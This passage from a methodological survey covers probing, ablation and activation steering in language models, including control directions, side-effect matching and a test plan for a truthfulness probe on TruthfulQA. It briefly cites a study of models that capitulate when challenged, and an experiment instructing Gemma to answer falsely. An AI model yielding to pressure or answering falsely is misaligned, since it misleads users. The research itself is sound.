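|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
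| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing phrase boundaries did not lower BERT's word-prediction accuracy, although a probe could identify them well (guessing would be right about 59% of the time). Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, but six is too few to establish a general rule. The phrase result depends on the task. When the word was hidden from BERT, as it is during training, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. The random control is necessary because BERT's hidden state has only 768 numbers, so removing any 738 directions, as in the top row, destroys most of it.

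Repeated removal reversed Jiang's results. On two of the state-tracking tasks, removing one direction reduced small models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing up to 100 directions reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, compared with at most 4% for random directions. In the tenth, the average loss was 46%, and in one of the four training runs the model lost no accuracy after a complete removal. The near-zero effects of removing one direction therefore came mostly from a flaw in the test, and the same may be true of Maiya and colleagues' result.

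### Why a removal test can still mislead

Even repeated removal can miss information. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that removal had almost no effect on a reasoning task, and suggests that the method may have removed too little of a property stored in many places. In two larger models, Jiang's procedure seldom reduced probe accuracy to chance when removing up to 256 directions. Linear probes also can't detect information in a non-linear form.

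Later layers can also hide the effect of removing a direction. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another often compensated. Part of this compensation is mechanical, because removing a component usually shortens the hidden state vector and the normalisation step then scales up what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that this rescaling alone can offset around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average. So if removing a direction has little effect, this is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

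The opposite error is also possible, because zero can be far from the usual readings. Suppose the readings along a direction average 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones. Setting them all to 0 erases the difference but moves every hidden state far outside the usual range, while setting them all to 5 erases it with much less disturbance. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares these two replacements and treats each removal as a shift in the hidden state whose size depends on the replacement value.

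A direction that has already failed validation makes a good negative control. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses one to study models that give in when challenged. If removing the rejected direction also changed the behaviour, the cause would be general disruption.

The result of a removal test is still a poor reason to accept or reject a controller. Makelov and colleagues showed that a push can work through a route the model does not normally use, and guided decoding needs only an accurate score. A removal test helps explain why a controller succeeds or fails and can suggest that it may behave unexpectedly on new prompts, but only testing an intervention like the planned one can show whether control works.

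### Comparing the predicted effect with the actual one

Sparse autoencoders break each hidden state into a sum of a few directions, called features. Researchers often steer with these features, choosing those whose activity correlates with a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) tested whether such correlations predict the effect of an intervention. The tests used GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers.

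For each feature, the researchers fitted a simple linear probe that predicted the log-probability of the right answer from the hidden state's position along the feature's direction. The probe's slope predicts how much that log-probability should change when the hidden state is pushed along the direction. They compared the slope with the model's gradient, which gives the exact effect of a very small push. The median effect was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the predicted size, depending on the model.

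The probe also often got the direction of the change wrong. When Guo and colleagues removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because predictions of no change counted as errors. It often made this prediction for features that mattered, because it read only the last token, while removing a feature also affected earlier tokens.

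Guo and colleagues trace the gap to three causes:

- The answer's probability may follow a curve, so the slope across many prompts differs from the slope at any one of them.
- The probe credits a feature with the effects of everything that varies along with it. If the hidden state is (x, x) and the output equals the second number, a probe on the first number predicts an effect of 1 per unit, but pushing that number does nothing.
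- When a feature is removed, the size of the change differs between prompts, and so does the model's sensitivity to it.

Each slope was estimated from at most 11 prompts, so noise probably exaggerates some of them, although the study's own checks for noise supported the same conclusion. Testing a probe with the gradient before steering takes little compute, because it needs only one backward pass per prompt. The test works only for moderate pushes. At five times a feature's largest natural activity, most actual effects differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half.

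Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a similar test to a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.98. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions falsely, then removed parts of its hidden state:

| Part removed | "True" or "False" answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features important to both the probe and the answer | 12.1% |
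| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its score about three times as much as the shared features did, but changed about half as many answers. The random features are a weak control because most features are inactive at any moment, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. In a separate run with the shared features, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

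### Pushes along random and shuffled directions

A steering test needs control directions because steering along almost any direction has some effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering along a single random direction lowered the frequency of one type of story event by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. Probe-guided steering raised and lowered the frequency by much more, but comparing it only with the unsteered model would have given a wrong estimate of the size of its effect.

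One random direction is not enough. If k of N control directions do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

(k + 1)/(N + 1)

With 19 controls, the real direction must beat all of them to reach 0.05.

*SteerCheck* (2026) compares three controls: random directions, random combinations of the eight axes along which hidden states vary most, and shuffled directions. A shuffled direction comes from the same pairs of examples as the mean difference, but with the sign of each pair's difference flipped at random. It is a demanding control because it differs from the real direction only in its labels.

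However, a direction computed from shuffled labels can still align with the real one. Suppose each pair's difference consists of a part shared by all pairs and an equally long random part. Averaging the differences after randomly flipping their signs shrinks both parts by about the same factor, so scaling the average back to full length restores the shared part along with the random one. In half of the shuffles, the cosine similarity to the real direction will then be above 0.56 or below −0.56, however many pairs there are. A researcher should therefore report this similarity for every shuffled control.

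### Equal side effects and an independent judge

The control pushes should have the same side effect as the real one, as well as the same length. The KL divergence caused by a small push grows with the square of its strength, so a push that produces a divergence of 0.08 on neutral sentences at strength 4 should produce about 0.02 at strength 2. A second measurement can confirm this. Sadeghi and Becker caution that two pushes with equal effects on neutral text may still disrupt the task by different amounts.

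Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, adds a limit on lost ability. For four models and seven behaviours, Raj picked the steering strength with the largest effect among those that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a limit, then tested it unchanged on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still had the effect and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% at 3 points. Part of this failure rate is statistical, because Raj required the whole 95% interval to stay within the limit. If steering changes whether 4% of 1,500 answers are correct, the interval extends 1 point below the estimate, so even a harmless setting would fail the 1-point limit about half the time. The real directions clearly beat random, shuffled and equal-side-effect controls, but the effects did not always carry over from multiple-choice questions to free text.

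The test should also compare steering with prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that no method of steering hidden states was better than prompting overall when the comparison included a broad range of side effects.

Whatever controls are used, the final measure must come from judging the generated text. The probe's own score is unsuitable because steering raises it directly and selection favours answers the probe scores too highly. A second probe trained on the same data probably shares the first one's errors. A person, or a language model given reference answers, should judge each text without being told which method produced it.

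### A test plan for the truthfulness probe

This plan tests one open chat model on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The researcher assigns 300 questions to training, 117 to choosing settings and 400 to the final test, keeping all answers to a question in the same split. 2,000 questions from PopQA test the model's knowledge of ordinary facts. The researcher uses neutral sentences to measure the side effect and MMLU to measure general ability. Using reference answers, a language model grades each response as true or false and as informative or not, and a person checks 100 of its grades.

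1. **Test the probe as a detector.** Compare it with a classifier that uses only answer length and token probabilities, and with probes trained on labels shuffled among answers of similar length. If the 95% interval for its advantage in AUROC over either one includes zero, stop and use the simpler signal.
2. **Remove the information.** Remove probe directions until a new probe is close to guessing, and compare the result with removing as many random directions. This step has no pass mark, for the reasons above.
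3. **Choose and freeze the settings.** Use the 117 questions to set the layer, strength, threshold and penalty on large weights, judging each by the graded text.
4. **Run the final test once for each use.**

| Use | Controls | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the probe direction | No push; the mean difference, 19 random and 19 shuffled directions at an equal side effect; a written instruction to be accurate | The share of true and informative answers does not rise, or any random or shuffled direction does as well |
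| Choosing tokens or answers by the score | Ordinary sampling; the same selection rule with token probability as the score; a majority vote where answers are short | The probe does no better than the best control, or more candidates raise its score while the share of true answers falls |
| Deciding when to push | A constant push, weakened until it spoils as many right answers; a gate based on entropy; a gate that opens at random equally often | The probe's gate does not correct more wrong answers than each control |

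To test the last use, the researcher should push along the mean difference or whichever direction did best in the first test, so that a poor steering direction does not make a good gate look bad. The researcher should also measure the probe's AUROC on text the model writes while the controller is running, using hidden states saved before each push.

In every row, a loss of more than 3 points on MMLU also counts as failure, and so does an improvement whose 95% interval includes zero. The second rule is strict because a method that works can fail it when the test isn't sensitive enough. If a method switches 20% of the answers between correct and incorrect, the interval for the change in accuracy is about ±4.4 points with 400 questions and ±2.0 with 2,000. A real gain of 3 points could easily go undetected on TruthfulQA alone. Failing the second rule is therefore a reason not to deploy the controller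 yet, but it doesn't show that the method can't work.
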